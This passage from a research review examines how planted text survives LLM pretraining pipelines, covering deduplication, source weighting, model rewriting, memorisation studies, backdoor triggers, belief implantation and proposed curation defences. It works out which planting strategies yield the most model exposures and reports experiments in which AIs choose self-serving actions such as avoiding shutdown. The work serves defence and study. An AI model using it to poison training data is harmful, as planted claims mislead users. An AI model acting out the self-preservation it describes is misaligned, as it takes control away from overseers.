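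Fourteen of the 34 answers were responses to NewsGuard's very specific questions, and the other 20 were responses to questions the researchers had written to match details in Pravda stories. The researchers' three questions about widely debunked claims produced no such answers. They conclude that the links reflect "data voids", topics on which a search finds few reliable sources, and that there is little evidence of grooming.

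The explanation fits the search results well, but it is weaker as an argument against deliberate planting. The researchers reasoned that successful grooming would produce links on all kinds of questions. But planted text is most likely to be noticed where nobody else has written anything, so links confined to obscure topics fit either explanation. The researchers also acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose. Their sample was small, and they collected it on one day in April 2025 from models that developers have since replaced.

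The test also doesn't measure what is in the training data. A link in an answer shows that a search engine found the page, which no pretraining filter or deduplication step could have prevented. DFRLab points out that a developer can block a retrieved page's site, while text that a model has learned from stays in its parameters until retraining. The claim that M favours S would normally fall in a data void, because hardly anyone else would have written about which supplier M prefers.

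## What do source weighting and rewriting by a model do to a distributed poison?

A survival rate is the share of planted documents that stay in a corpus. It doesn't measure how often a model trains on them, because developers repeat some of the surviving text during training and leave some of it out. Some developers also have a second model reword part of the text before training. Either step can raise or lower the amount of a distributed poison that reaches the model.

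### How developers set the weights

*BaichuanSEED* (Dong, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a report on a Chinese and English model, treats deduplication as a kind of weighting. Each document has a probability of appearing in training, and removing a duplicate sets its probability to zero.

The Dolma 3 team used a tool called WebOrganizer to sort its data into 24 topics, then trained tiny models of 30 million parameters on different mixtures of those topics, with about five models per topic. It used the results to fit formulas that predict any mixture's score on each test task, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. The search could repeat a topic at most about four to seven times.

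The winning mixture held far more science, technology and software text than the web does. It improved average task performance for models of a billion parameters, though 13 of 54 tasks got slightly worse. According to *Olmo 3*, the weights depend on the benchmarks, so benchmarks that stress coding yield a mixture that is good for coding. A false claim on a software page therefore probably gets more exposure than the same claim in a column about purchasing.

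Dividing the tokens used in training by the tokens available gives the average number of times the model saw each source's text. Reflection publishes this figure for Beam, and the figures for Dolma 3 follow from the published totals:

| Corpus | Source | Average times seen |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Web pages about mathematics | 4.5 |
| Dolma 3 | Educational code | 3.0 |
| Dolma 3 | Scientific PDFs | 0.83 |
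| Dolma 3 | Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.68 |
| Dolma 3 | Other web pages | 0.55 |
| Beam | Code | 2.32 |
| Beam | Science, technology and mathematics | 2.11 |
| Beam | English web | 1.51 |
| Beam | Web in other languages | 0.71 |

The averages for the two corpora are not directly comparable, because Dolma 3's include web pages in quality bands that the team never used, while Beam's cover only text that Reflection had selected. In both corpora, technical text gets several times the exposure of some other sources. Wikipedia text, which many classifiers use as an example of good writing, appeared less than once on average in Dolma 3.

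Within a source, the weight also depends on quality. *Olmo 3* gives an example curve that drops the worst 40% of a topic's text and repeats the best 5% seven times. Reflection uses a flatter curve for Beam's English web text, keeping the top nine of twenty quality bands and repeating none more than about twice. In its tests, the number of bands that worked best rose from three for the smallest models to six for the largest, and Reflection chose nine because the final run was larger still. If other developers find the same, bigger runs will admit more planted pages but repeat each one less.

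Zhang and colleagues found that the Gopher rule about letters removed most of Poison Fountain's documentation, but Beam's treatment of technical pages weakens this protection. Reflection found that such filters would discard 80% to 88% of the technical web text it wanted, so it separates pages on mathematics, code and science early and gives them their own filters. Those pages are then among the sources that Beam repeats most. Reflection's own filters might still remove false documentation, but nobody has tested them on it.

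### Repeating good text

Strict filtering leaves little text, while large training runs need a great deal. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over the ten-times-larger corpus from which a classifier had selected it. Ten passes gave the better model at several sizes of training run, provided that weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small and makes it less prone to memorise, was raised. Fresh text of the same quality was better still. With the default weight decay, a 12.6-billion-parameter model scored 0.550 after a single pass and 0.489 after ten passes over a tenth as much text.

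With the switch to ten passes, an average page has a one-in-ten chance of selection and then gets ten exposures, so its expected exposure stays at one. Only pages with a better-than-average chance of selection gain. DCLM's classifier, run alone, accepted 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text, so similar text that reached the classifier would average 4.3 exposures instead of one.

Fang and colleagues also found that the number of copies a document has on the web is a sign of quality, at least in text that has already passed strict filters. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on small samples of DCLM-Baseline. A random sample scored 44.4 on average over 22 tasks. A sample limited to one copy of each document with at least seven duplicates scored 45.8, although this rule removed more than 96% of the documents. Their best method for that setting ranked each document by classifier score and by number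 of copies, then used the worse rank.

Ranking documents by number of copies would work against a distributed poison. A column that appeared once, on one site, would rank near the bottom however well it was written. A pasted paragraph with 300 copies would rank high and could survive if the classifier also scored it well.

In the experience of Dong and colleagues, by contrast, web text that occurs very often tends to harm a model. They removed 88% of their Common Crawl tokens by deduplicating the whole collection at once. The two findings may be compatible, because Dong and colleagues started from the raw crawl, where the most frequent text is largely templates and junk, while Fang and colleagues started from text that a classifier had already approved. The Dolma 3 team knew that copies were linked to quality but chose not to use that link, because they wanted a clean corpus in which they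 could control repetition themselves.

When deduplication finds two similar pages, *Olmo 3* keeps the most recently crawled version, Dong and colleagues keep the longest, and Reflection ranks the pages by source and quality. The choice rarely matters for a distributed poison, whose texts resemble nothing else, but it does matter if someone republishes a genuine article with a changed sentence. Keeping the newest version could then replace the original with the altered one, and keeping the longest could favour a version with an added paragraph. Ranking by source would normally keep the established publisher's text. The choice may also set the weight of the retained page, because that page is weighted by its own source.

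### Raising the share of curated text late in training

Some developers change the mixture towards the end of the run. For the Index models, Li and colleagues at the Chinese video site Bilibili used a 2.8-trillion-token mixture, about 10% of which was curated text such as books, encyclopedias, academic papers and scientific material. They raised that share substantially for the last 400 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. In a test with four smaller runs, the one that combined extra curated text with a steep late drop in the learning rate scored best. With a more gradual drop, the extra curated text made the result slightly worse.

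Text seen late in training can have a large effect. When the same team used instructions with answers for 7% of the late mixture, the score on a general-knowledge test rose from 43.75 to 51.21. Instructions resemble test questions, so an ordinary web page would probably do much less. The late change in the mixture still weakens a poison that repeats one claim across ordinary websites, because those sites make up less of the text at that stage, and it helps a poison that has reached an encyclopedia or a collection of papers.

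*Introspective X Training* (2026), which describes a method that gives the model notes on the quality of its training text, reports cutting the share of high-quality Common Crawl text in Olmo 3's midtraining mixture from 21.46% to 7.50%. The researchers made the cut because they considered the quality notes less reliable for such mixed material. The average page from that source then appeared 0.35 times, while two sets of mathematics text in the same mixture appeared 2.11 times each, about six times as often.

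### Counting exposures

All these steps fit into one sum. Call each group of text with its own weight a source, whether it is a website collection, a topic or a quality band. Then

exposures = sum over sources of (documents placed × survival rate × times the model sees each survivor)

The survival rate here covers deduplication and filtering, and the last factor covers weighting.

To see how the factors interact, suppose that someone has 1,000 full pages to plant, either as copies of one text or as 1,000 different texts with the same claim. The example rests on these assumptions:

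- Deduplication compares all the copies and leaves one, and that one passes every filter.
- Each varied text has a 5.5% chance of surviving. Dolma 3 let through planted comments at this rate, and it stands in here for full pages.
- All the survivors in a given case have the same weight.

| Planted text | Survivors | Times seen | Exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 copies, band repeated four times | 1 | 4 | 4 |
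| 1,000 varied texts | 55 | 1 | 55 |
| 1,000 varied texts, band repeated four times | 55 | 4 | 220 |
| 1,000 varied texts, source weighted at one tenth | 55 | 0.1 | 5.5 |

A weight of one tenth means that each surviving text has a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the run. The 5.5 is an average, and the actual number of texts in the run would nearly always be between 1 and 10. The source averages published for Dolma 3 and Beam are all above a tenth, though the quality bands that developers leave out have a weight of zero.

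When varied texts and copies get the same weight, the varied texts have 55 times as many exposures. This advantage comes entirely from deduplication, since weighting scales both counts equally. The counts come close only if the varied texts and the copies land in differently weighted parts of the data. For example, copies in a band that is repeated four times in training get 4 exposures, while varied texts in a source weighted at a tenth get 5.5.

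The first assumption, that the one remaining copy passes the filters, favors the identical copies. If that copy had the same 5.5% chance of passing as any other page, it would average 0.055 exposures instead of 1, and the varied texts would produce 1,000 times as many. Varying short comments would not add exposures, since deduplication leaves identical ones in place.

Weighting also leaves the poison's share of its own source unchanged. If a developer showed the model FineWeb-2's Uyghur text half as often, the model would see state media and everything else in Uyghur half as often, and state media would still supply 17.8% of those pages.

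Four readings of one text add the same amount to the sum as one reading each of four texts, but they may affect a model differently.

### One source or many

Spreading a poison over many sources does not increase its exposures by itself. Suppose the model sees one source four times and nine others with a weight of one tenth each. With the same 5.5% survival rate, 1,000 varied texts give 220 exposures if they are all in the heavily weighted source, 5.5 if they are all in one of the others, and about 27 if they are spread evenly over all ten.

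A planter who picks one source at random also averages 27 exposures, but nine times out of ten gets 5.5. Spreading documents across sources therefore protects a planter who doesn't know the weights from a low result, but gives one who does know them fewer exposures than using only the best source. This gives developers some reason to keep their weights private, though secrecy lowers the result only for planters who would otherwise have chosen the best source. Graf and colleagues point out that open corpora publish both their sources and their tools, but leave unresolved how much an attacker could gain from that.

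Spreading copies of a document across sources helps more of them survive when a developer deduplicates each source separately, since one copy can remain in each. *Olmo 3* describes separate deduplication for web pages and scientific PDFs. Reflection deduplicates within each source and then across the whole mixture, which removes this advantage.

A cap per site limits how many pages any one website can contribute, so each site adds to the sum either its number of surviving texts or the cap, whichever is smaller. With a cap of ten, 55 surviving texts on one site would shrink to ten, but the same texts spread over eleven sites, five on each, would all stay. The cap therefore mainly limits concentrated campaigns. A cap of 1,000 would reduce the Pravda network's 3.6 million articles, on about 150 sites, to at most about 150,000 pages.

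A cap on the number of pages per site does nothing against poison posted as comments on other people's sites, because it counts the host's pages. It would also cut pages from large forums and encyclopedias, where thousands of people write on one site. Neither *Olmo 3* nor Reflection lists a per-site cap among its main steps for curating web text.

### When a model rewrites the text

Graf and colleagues use WRAP (web rephrase augmented pretraining) as their example of rewriting. In this 2024 method, a model rephrases noisy pages in the style of a better source, such as Wikipedia. Rewriting is attractive because it can improve performance. When the Olmo 3 team had a model rewrite web pages about mathematics and added the result to a short training run, the score on a test of competition problems rose by 18.5 points.

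Most commercial recipes are secret, so it is hard to establish how many developers do this. Dong and colleagues deliberately used no model-written text. The Olmo 3 team used it only in midtraining, where about 31 billion of the 100 billion tokens are questions, explanations and code that a model produced from existing material. Those 31 billion tokens equal about 0.5% of the amount of text used in pretraining. The team also tested several sets of rewritten web pages from Nvidia's Nemotron project and rejected most of them, including one made by the WRAP method, because they did worse than natural text.

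Reflection also rewrites text only during midtraining, whose first stage has 850 billion tokens, 90% of them new data. Models turn papers, textbooks and code into problems, tutorials and discussions. Both pipelines rewrite mostly selected material, so the columnist's complaint about M and S would probably never be rewritten.

Graf and colleagues tested what would happen if it did. They put four kinds of poison into pages that had already passed all the filters, using between 257 and 310 documents for each kind. They cut each page into pieces of at most 225 words and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase every piece separately in the style of Wikipedia. After joining the pieces again, they checked what remained:

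| Poison | What had to remain | Documents | Remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | The trigger and the garbled text | 257 | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by an exact repetition of the question | The repetition | 310 | 1.0% |
| A trigger followed by a harmful answer | The trigger | 300 | 6.7% |
| The same documents | The content of the answer | 300 | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company or product beats its rival | The claim | 300 | 65.3% |

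Simple text matching settled the repetition and trigger cases, and GPT-4.1, a stronger model, judged the others. The first two rows are based on three documents each. The trigger was a meaningless four-letter string, and other triggers did no better.

A model that paraphrases a paragraph keeps its apparent meaning and changes the wording. Random characters and odd strings mean nothing, so they look like errors to correct. Exact repetition adds no meaning, so good prose would leave it out. But a claim such as "Boeing is better than Airbus" is itself the meaning of the sentence, so a faithful paraphrase has to keep it.

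Graf and colleagues do not explain why a third of the claims disappeared. Each claim was a question and answer of about 38 words surrounded by unrelated text, and the model may have merged or dropped sentences that didn't fit. About half of the surviving claims also lost their question-and-answer layout.

Rewriting would therefore disable the backdoor in most of the shared-trigger documents in the test. It often kept the harmful answer but removed the trigger string, which leaves ordinary harmful text. In the example with 1,000 varied texts, about 36 of the 55 that remained would still make their claim after rewriting. If each of those 55 contained a trigger, only about four would keep it.

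If the developer also keeps the original pages, as some recipes might, rewriting adds 36 claims to the 55 originals and increases the exposure to 91. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that an encyclopedic restyling lifted about 6% of all pages over FineWeb-Edu's cut-off, so rewriting before the quality filter could let in planted text that the filter would otherwise have rejected.

Rewriting could also produce new versions of a planted claim. If deduplication cut 1,000 copies of a page to one, and a pipeline then wrote five paraphrases of that page that each kept the claim 65.3% of the time, the model would be trained on the claim in about three new wordings. The repeated copies would have been replaced by pages that make the same claim but differ too much for near-duplicate removal to catch. This is an inference, because Graf and colleagues made only one paraphrase per document and none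 of these reports tests several.

Developers do make several texts from one source, though. The Dolma 3 corpus has 6.7 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, while the Olmo 3 team's pool of reading questions built from Wikipedia passages has 22.3 million. For another set, the team had a model write 100 new mathematics problems from each of 7,500 exercises.

Reflection uses language models to judge whether its rewritten tutorials are accurate and faithful to their sources. The accuracy check could stop a false statement about gravity, but a claim about which supplier M favours has no reference answer, and the faithfulness check would score a rewrite higher for preserving it.

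The purchase reports might survive rewriting less well than the open claim. A close paraphrase of the bakery's story would probably keep M, S and the flour sacks, since those are most of its content. But a model that turned the page into an exam question or a list of key facts could easily drop the supplier's name as a detail, and the order would then no longer count towards the pattern. Nobody has tested how rewriting affects split-fact poison.

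## Does a model learn as much from varied texts as from repeated ones?

A model trained on one paragraph 300 times mainly learns the wording, so it can continue the paragraph from its opening. A model trained on 300 different texts making the same claim retains less of any particular wording, but is more likely to give the claim in answer to a new question. Someone who wants future chatbots to say that M favours S needs the second effect. How many varied texts that takes is much less certain, because most experiments used far more text than a planter could get through a pipeline, or trained a finished model further instead of pretraining one.

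### What copies teach

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often each 100-character passage occurred in the training data of models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and how often it occurred in text the models generated freely. Passages with ten copies in the training data were generated about 1,000 times as often as passages with one copy, not ten times as often, as they would be if models repeated text in proportion to how often they had seen it. Passages with a single copy were hardly ever generated.

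*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reported a similar pattern for passages with 2 to 900 copies. The share that a model could reproduce rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, although a few copies were sometimes enough.

For this kind of learning, deduplication weakens a repeated-copy poison more than one would expect from counting exposures. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model trained on C4 with long repeated passages removed reproduced about 20 times less of its training text than a model trained on the original C4.

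Neither study controlled which passages had many copies. Text repeated many times on the web is often formulaic, which may make it easy for a model to remember. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing at random how many times to insert each text, from 0 to 256. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models still memorized texts better when they were inserted more often, and the larger model needed fewer copies to do so.

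The same number of copies had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. The 1-billion-parameter model did not retain texts it saw only in the first quarter of training, but it retained texts from the last quarter better than texts spread over the whole run. Someone who plants a page normally can't choose when the model trains on it.

### What varied wording teaches

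A model can know a text by heart and still be unable to use what it states. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with 100,000 invented people. Each person had a six-sentence biography giving a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work. The experiment had three steps:

1. They pretrained a small model from scratch on nothing but the biographies, until it could predict the facts in them almost perfectly.
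2. They fine-tuned the model, meaning that they trained it further on a narrower set of text. This set contained questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"
3. They asked the same six questions about the other half.

With one biography per person, the model answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came directly after the name. Larger models, up to 682 million parameters, did no better after more than 1,000 passes over the data.

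Accuracy rose to 96.6% with five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order. Both kinds of variety contributed, as five wordings in a fixed order gave 41% and the same sentences in five orders gave 70%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a simple classifier could read a person's employer from the model's internal state just after it had processed the person's name. The classifier was right about 2% of the time when the model had trained on one biography per person, and nearly always when it had trained on five varied ones. With only one biography, the model had tied the employer to the sentences that came before it in the text, which let it recite the biography but didn't help it answer a question that contained only the name.

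By analogy, a model trained on one repeated paragraph about purchasing might produce S only after the sentence that precedes S in that paragraph. The column, the forum answer and the buyer's story share only M, S and the relation between them, so those are the only common features a model trained on all three can learn.

The gap is probably smaller in real pretraining, judging by two of Allen-Zhu and Li's results. First, when they gave varied biographies to only some of the people, accuracy also rose significantly for the people who still had one each, as if the model had learned in general to store facts under names. The web already describes many people and companies in many ways, so a model trained on it should learn this before it sees M. Second, when they mixed questions and answers about half of the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the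 other half, even though each person had only one biography. Pretraining corpora also contain many questions and answers.

Wei and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison on real web text. They mixed biographies into DCLM's corpus, training one pair of models on exact copies and another pair on paraphrases. After 16 copies, the models trained on exact copies could almost always fill in a missing detail if the prompt supplied the rest of the biography, but they did much worse when it supplied only the name. On the name-only test, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases beat the one trained on copies, provided that each biography had appeared many times.

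The same pair of models gave a less clear result on exam questions. The researchers had also inserted paraphrased questions and answers from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the model trained on these paraphrases failed to answer the original questions. They suspect that a model given only a handful of examples memorises them without learning the task. A claim that M favours S attaches one fact to one name, as a line in a biography does, so the biography result is the better guide. But that result comes from one pair of runs, and the advantage appeared only in the larger model.

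### Partial copies

Many texts on the web partly repeat one another. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much an altered copy of a text counts towards memorising the original. They continued the pretraining of four small models on data that contained a 100-token passage and altered versions of it. They tested how reliably they could tell from a model's predictions that the passage had been in the data, and worked out how many exact copies would have given the same result. If ten altered versions have the same effect as six exact copies, each counts as 0.6 of a copy.

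| Altered version | Worth, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10% of tokens replaced at random | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 15% replaced at random | 0.43 |
| 50% replaced at random | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

A copy of a passage with 15 random words in it made the model memorise the original more than any paraphrase did, even though the copy no longer made sense and the paraphrases kept the meaning. The paraphrases that shared the most four-token runs with the original contributed the most to memorisation. Shilov and colleagues conclude that models memorise mainly through shared wording, and that shared meaning plays a small part. They add that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

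This doesn't contradict Allen-Zhu and Li, who test whether a model can answer a question about a fact, while Shilov and colleagues test whether it has kept a particular passage. By Shilov and colleagues' measure, 300 paraphrases of one paragraph about M would be worth between 39 and 102 copies of it, and independently written texts would be worth less still because they share less wording. By Allen-Zhu and Li's measure, the independently written texts might be worth more than the copies.

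Deduplication at the usual settings leaves many partial copies in place. Shilov and colleagues studied SlimPajama, a corpus whose makers had already removed near-duplicate documents. They searched it for variants of passages that still occurred about 1,000 times and found that each also had about 4,000 close variants, many from templates such as Wikipedia's articles on French communes. Removing every repeated run of 50 tokens would still leave thousands of looser variants. A poisoning campaign that used lightly edited copies could therefore keep part of the effect of repetition after deduplication.

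### Planted claims in a pretraining run

Graf and colleagues tested whether planted preferences between rivals change a model, using text that might appear in a comment section. For each pair of rivals they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the same side, put 40 of them into the training data, and held back 20 for testing. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens of Dolma 3 web text per parameter. The poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. It was formatted as a transcript with "User" and "Assistant" labels, a question and answer marked "Q" and "A", or plain sentences without labels.

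The test compares two versions of each held-back answer that are identical except that the rivals' names are swapped. A model with no preference should assign a higher probability to the version that favours the planted side about half the time. Models trained on clean data did so in 52% to 55% of cases. At the 0.1% rate, the poison raised this share by 17 to 21 percentage points at every size and in every format. The plain sentences, which would be hardest for a filter to detect, worked about as well as the labelled transcripts.

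The rates hide how many planted texts each model actually saw. The texts average about 38 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so a rough count is possible. A few of the results for the transcript format, ordered by that count, look like this:

| Parameters | Poison rate | Planted texts seen (estimate) | Shift before post-training | Shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 520 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
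| 260 million | 0.001% | 2,100 | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 5,200 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 10,400 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 260 million | 0.01% | 20,800 | +15.1 | +2.9 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 52,000 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 104,000 | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 1,040,000 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before post-training, the shift follows the number of planted texts much more closely than their share of the corpus. The smallest model, with 52,000 planted texts, and the largest, with 104,000, shifted by almost the same amount, although the rate in the largest was ten times lower. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to plant a trigger stays nearly constant as models grow, and something similar seems to hold for claims. The resemblance is loose, because about 250 documents made a trigger work fully, whereas 520 planted exchanges moved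 a preference by three points and it took thousands to move it by ten.

Model size may explain why this also appears to conflict with the dilution that Wei and colleagues found. They held model size fixed while the corpus grew, whereas Graf and colleagues used larger models for larger corpora. Larger models retain a text after fewer copies, which may offset the dilution.

The experiment can't show whether variety helped. The poison for each pair of rivals consisted of only 40 different exchanges, each repeated about 13 times at the smallest dose and about 26,000 times at the largest. As in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, the poison was a mixture of varied and repeated text. Results on the held-back questions show, however, that the models learned more than the 40 wordings. Nobody has run the same experiment with one wording repeated, or with every text different.

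It also starts from text already in the corpus. Dolma 3's curation would keep about 12 of 300 comments about M and S, far fewer than the lowest dose in the table.

### What post-training leaves

Graf and colleagues then put every model through the same short post-training on poison-free conversations about safety and general chat. At the 0.1% rate, about 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. The plain-sentence format had been as strong as the others before post-training, but afterward its shift was +9.0 points in the smallest model and −0.3 in the largest. With 20 held-back questions for each pair of rivals, a difference of a point or two is probably noise, so little or nothing of the plain-sentence poison seems to have remained in the largest model.

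By then, the poisoning rate hardly mattered. At the three rates, which spanned a hundredfold range, the 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the planted side 53.6%, 54.6% and 54.0% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the clean model.

The fading has at least two possible explanations. Post-training may overwrite the preference, or the model may keep it but associate it with web text, so that it no longer shows when the test uses chat format. The plain sentences look least like a chat, which fits the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the preference could come back when a user pastes in an article and asks the model to continue it. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* is less reassuring than these results, because it reported that preferences planted at a rate of 0.1% were still measurable after post-training. The trend in Graf and colleagues' work also stops at 1.3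 billion parameters, and extending it to a model several hundred times as large would be guesswork.

### Beliefs implanted with many documents

Safety researchers have developed a method called synthetic document fine-tuning, which closely resembles same-claim poison. They use it for purposes such as testing how models behave under false assumptions. A language model writes thousands of documents in different genres, such as news reports, textbook passages and commentary, that all take the same false claim for granted. The researchers then continue training a finished model on these documents by having it predict the text, as in pretraining.

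Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) report in *Believe It or Not* that training a model on many varied documents asserting a false fact often, but not always, gives it what they count as a genuine belief. They tested which features of the documents mattered by having Claude, Anthropic's model, revise them one feature at a time. Documents that agreed with one another and restated the false fact directly worked best. How realistic they looked mattered much less. Attributing the claim to credible people and institutions also added little, although replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests.

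The three hundred planted texts about M and S all agree, and consistent texts worked best in these results. The column and the forum answer, if they state the claim outright, should teach more than a story that only hints at it. The purchase reports never restate the claim directly. A claim on an obscure blog might teach a model about as much per reading as the same claim in a respected newspaper, in which case weighting by source would protect the model only by reducing the number of readings.

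The doses are large, however. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained 25 models, each on 10,000 documents about a single fact. It compared them with an approach that uses a few hundred documents per fact to train a model to accept whatever facts its prompt contains. This approach produced stronger belief than prompting alone, but the belief did not last when a user argued back over several turns. The beliefs from 10,000 documents held up better.

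Fine-tuning also favors a planted claim more than pretraining does, because the documents arrive together at the end of training, with no later data to dilute them. The timing results in *Hubble* suggest that the same 10,000 documents would have a weaker effect if they were scattered through a pretraining run.

### Documents about how AIs behave

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) put such documents into pretraining itself in *Alignment Pretraining*, to test whether a model behaves worse as an assistant if its training text is full of AIs that misbehave. They wrote questions that put an AI in a difficult situation and offered it two actions, one acceptable and one that served the AI's own interests, such as avoiding shutdown. For each of 2,671 such questions, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose badly, and about as many in which it chose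 well. The documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and plot summaries.

The team pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, and added one set of documents at about 1% of the total.

| Training data | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, questions without |
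|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

This experiment comes closest to testing same-claim poison at pretraining scale. Roughly 7 million documents about bad behaviour, the kind an attacker would plant, moved the model by 6 points on the situations they described and not at all on others. The same number of documents about good behaviour moved it by 36 points, and the effect carried over to new situations. A possible reason is that ordinary web text already contains a lot about AIs going wrong, so more of it adds little. If so, the effect of a planted claim depends heavily on what the rest of the corpus contains on the subject, and a claim about M and S, which the web doesn't cover, would not be weakened in this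 way.

The two sets also had different effects after post-training. With a standard instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model that had learned from ordinary text still made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on the good examples. The model trained on the bad examples also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on examples of bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

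The team produced larger effects on the model before post-training by adding 500 million tokens of documents near the end of the run than by spreading ten times as many over the whole run. For the documents about bad behaviour, some of the late insertions also led to a lasting increase after post-training. This agrees with what Wei and colleagues found for memorised text, and it means that poisons have more effect in the data that developers add at the end.

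Tice and colleagues acknowledge limits to their evidence. Their models answered two-way multiple-choice questions and had no chance to act, and pretraining cost too much to repeat the runs with different random seeds. The team also added its documents directly to the corpus, so they skipped any curation step, and a 1% share of a corpus is far more than any known campaign has reached.

Developers have started to use the same mechanism on purpose. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took pretrained models and, before alignment training, trained them on synthetic documents discussing their Model Spec, the text in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. Two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had described. Graf and colleagues found that post-training mostly erased a planted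 preference, but the midtraining results show that earlier documents can also change what post-training teaches.

### Facts that only add up together

The best evidence that a model could learn from split-fact poison is still *Connecting the Dots*, which includes tests involving an unnamed city and coin flips. In another of its tests, models fine-tuned only on input-output pairs from an unknown function could write down the function. As in the other tests, the models were fine-tuned on a single narrow task.

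Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, tested something closer to poisoning. They fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless details about a person's life and tastes. No single detail identified anyone, but together they matched Hitler's biography. The model took on his persona and gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In another experiment, they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When a prompt stated that the year was 1984, when the first film came out, the model switched to the goals of the murderous Terminator in that film. The researchers call this an inductive backdoor, because the model worked out both the trigger and the behaviour without having seen either in its fine-tuning data.

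Both results depend on pretraining, which had already taught the model who Hitler was and what happens in the films. The new details only had to point to that information. The purchase reports don't point to any such figure, which makes them a harder case than Betley and colleagues' 90 details.

No published experiment appears to have pretrained a model on harmless-looking facts spread thinly through ordinary web text and then asked it for the conclusion that follows from them. *PermaFrost*, a paper from April 2026, fine-tunes models on one explicit trigger, so its results belong with the backdoor experiments and are weak evidence about whether a model can combine facts from unrelated pages.

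## What could curation do differently, and at what cost?

Researchers have proposed several changes to curation aimed at planted text, but they have tested almost none of them on poison, and all of them would also remove honest text.

### Comments, sources and snapshots

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the pipeline. One is to separate readers' comments during text extraction and either delete them or run them through their own filters. This would cover any poison posted as a comment, whatever its wording, because it depends on where the text sits on the page. It would not affect pages on a planter's own site.

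Developers would lose little data by deleting the comments under articles, since Dolma 3's filters already remove about 93% of the genuine ones. They would lose much more by deleting the text visitors write on forums and question-and-answer sites, because that is the whole page. Separate filters for comments might remove less genuine text, but the usual rules would not work on such short texts. The planted comments averaged about 38 words, and Gopher's 50-word minimum would delete most comments of that length, planted or genuine.

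Graf and colleagues also suggest flagging pages that let anyone post without an account, or giving them less weight. Fewer than a quarter of the comment pages they found allowed this, so the rule would probably affect less than 1% of the crawl. Of 300 comments, Dolma 3 would keep 12. If a developer gave these pages a tenth of the usual weight, the model would read about one of those 12 on average. But the article above the comments would get the same low weight, although its author did nothing wrong.

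Zhang and colleagues point to another signal that doesn't depend on content: what people disclose online, as Reddit users had done for the sites the team traced. A blocklist of such sites would remove hardly any honest text, but it would miss a lot, since the undisclosed sites of Iocaine's developer supplied 88.5% of all the tool output the team found in the archive. Someone with a commercial reason to promote S would be even less likely to disclose it.

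Graf and colleagues' third proposal is to compare snapshots of the same page and treat the page as riskier if visitors' text appeared between crawls. Developers already have the older crawls, but they would need to compare them before deduplication discards the older copies. They could then train on the older version of a flagged page, which would keep the article and drop the additions. Comparing snapshots might also catch an altered sentence in a genuine article. However, training on the older version would lose honest discussion, corrections and updates, and the comparison could not help with a new page, which has no earlier version.

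Site owners could also require accounts, limit how fast visitors can post, or use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. WordPress runs on 85.2% of the pages with comments, so changing it could have a wide effect. However, tools that flag repetition would mostly stop pasted copies and would be much less effective against 300 differently worded comments.

### Checking facts and code

Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers verify factual claims, the functions that code calls, and what programs do. To test whether software could replace human reviewers, they gave six language models the same definitions of a defect that their reviewers had used for Poison Fountain's output.

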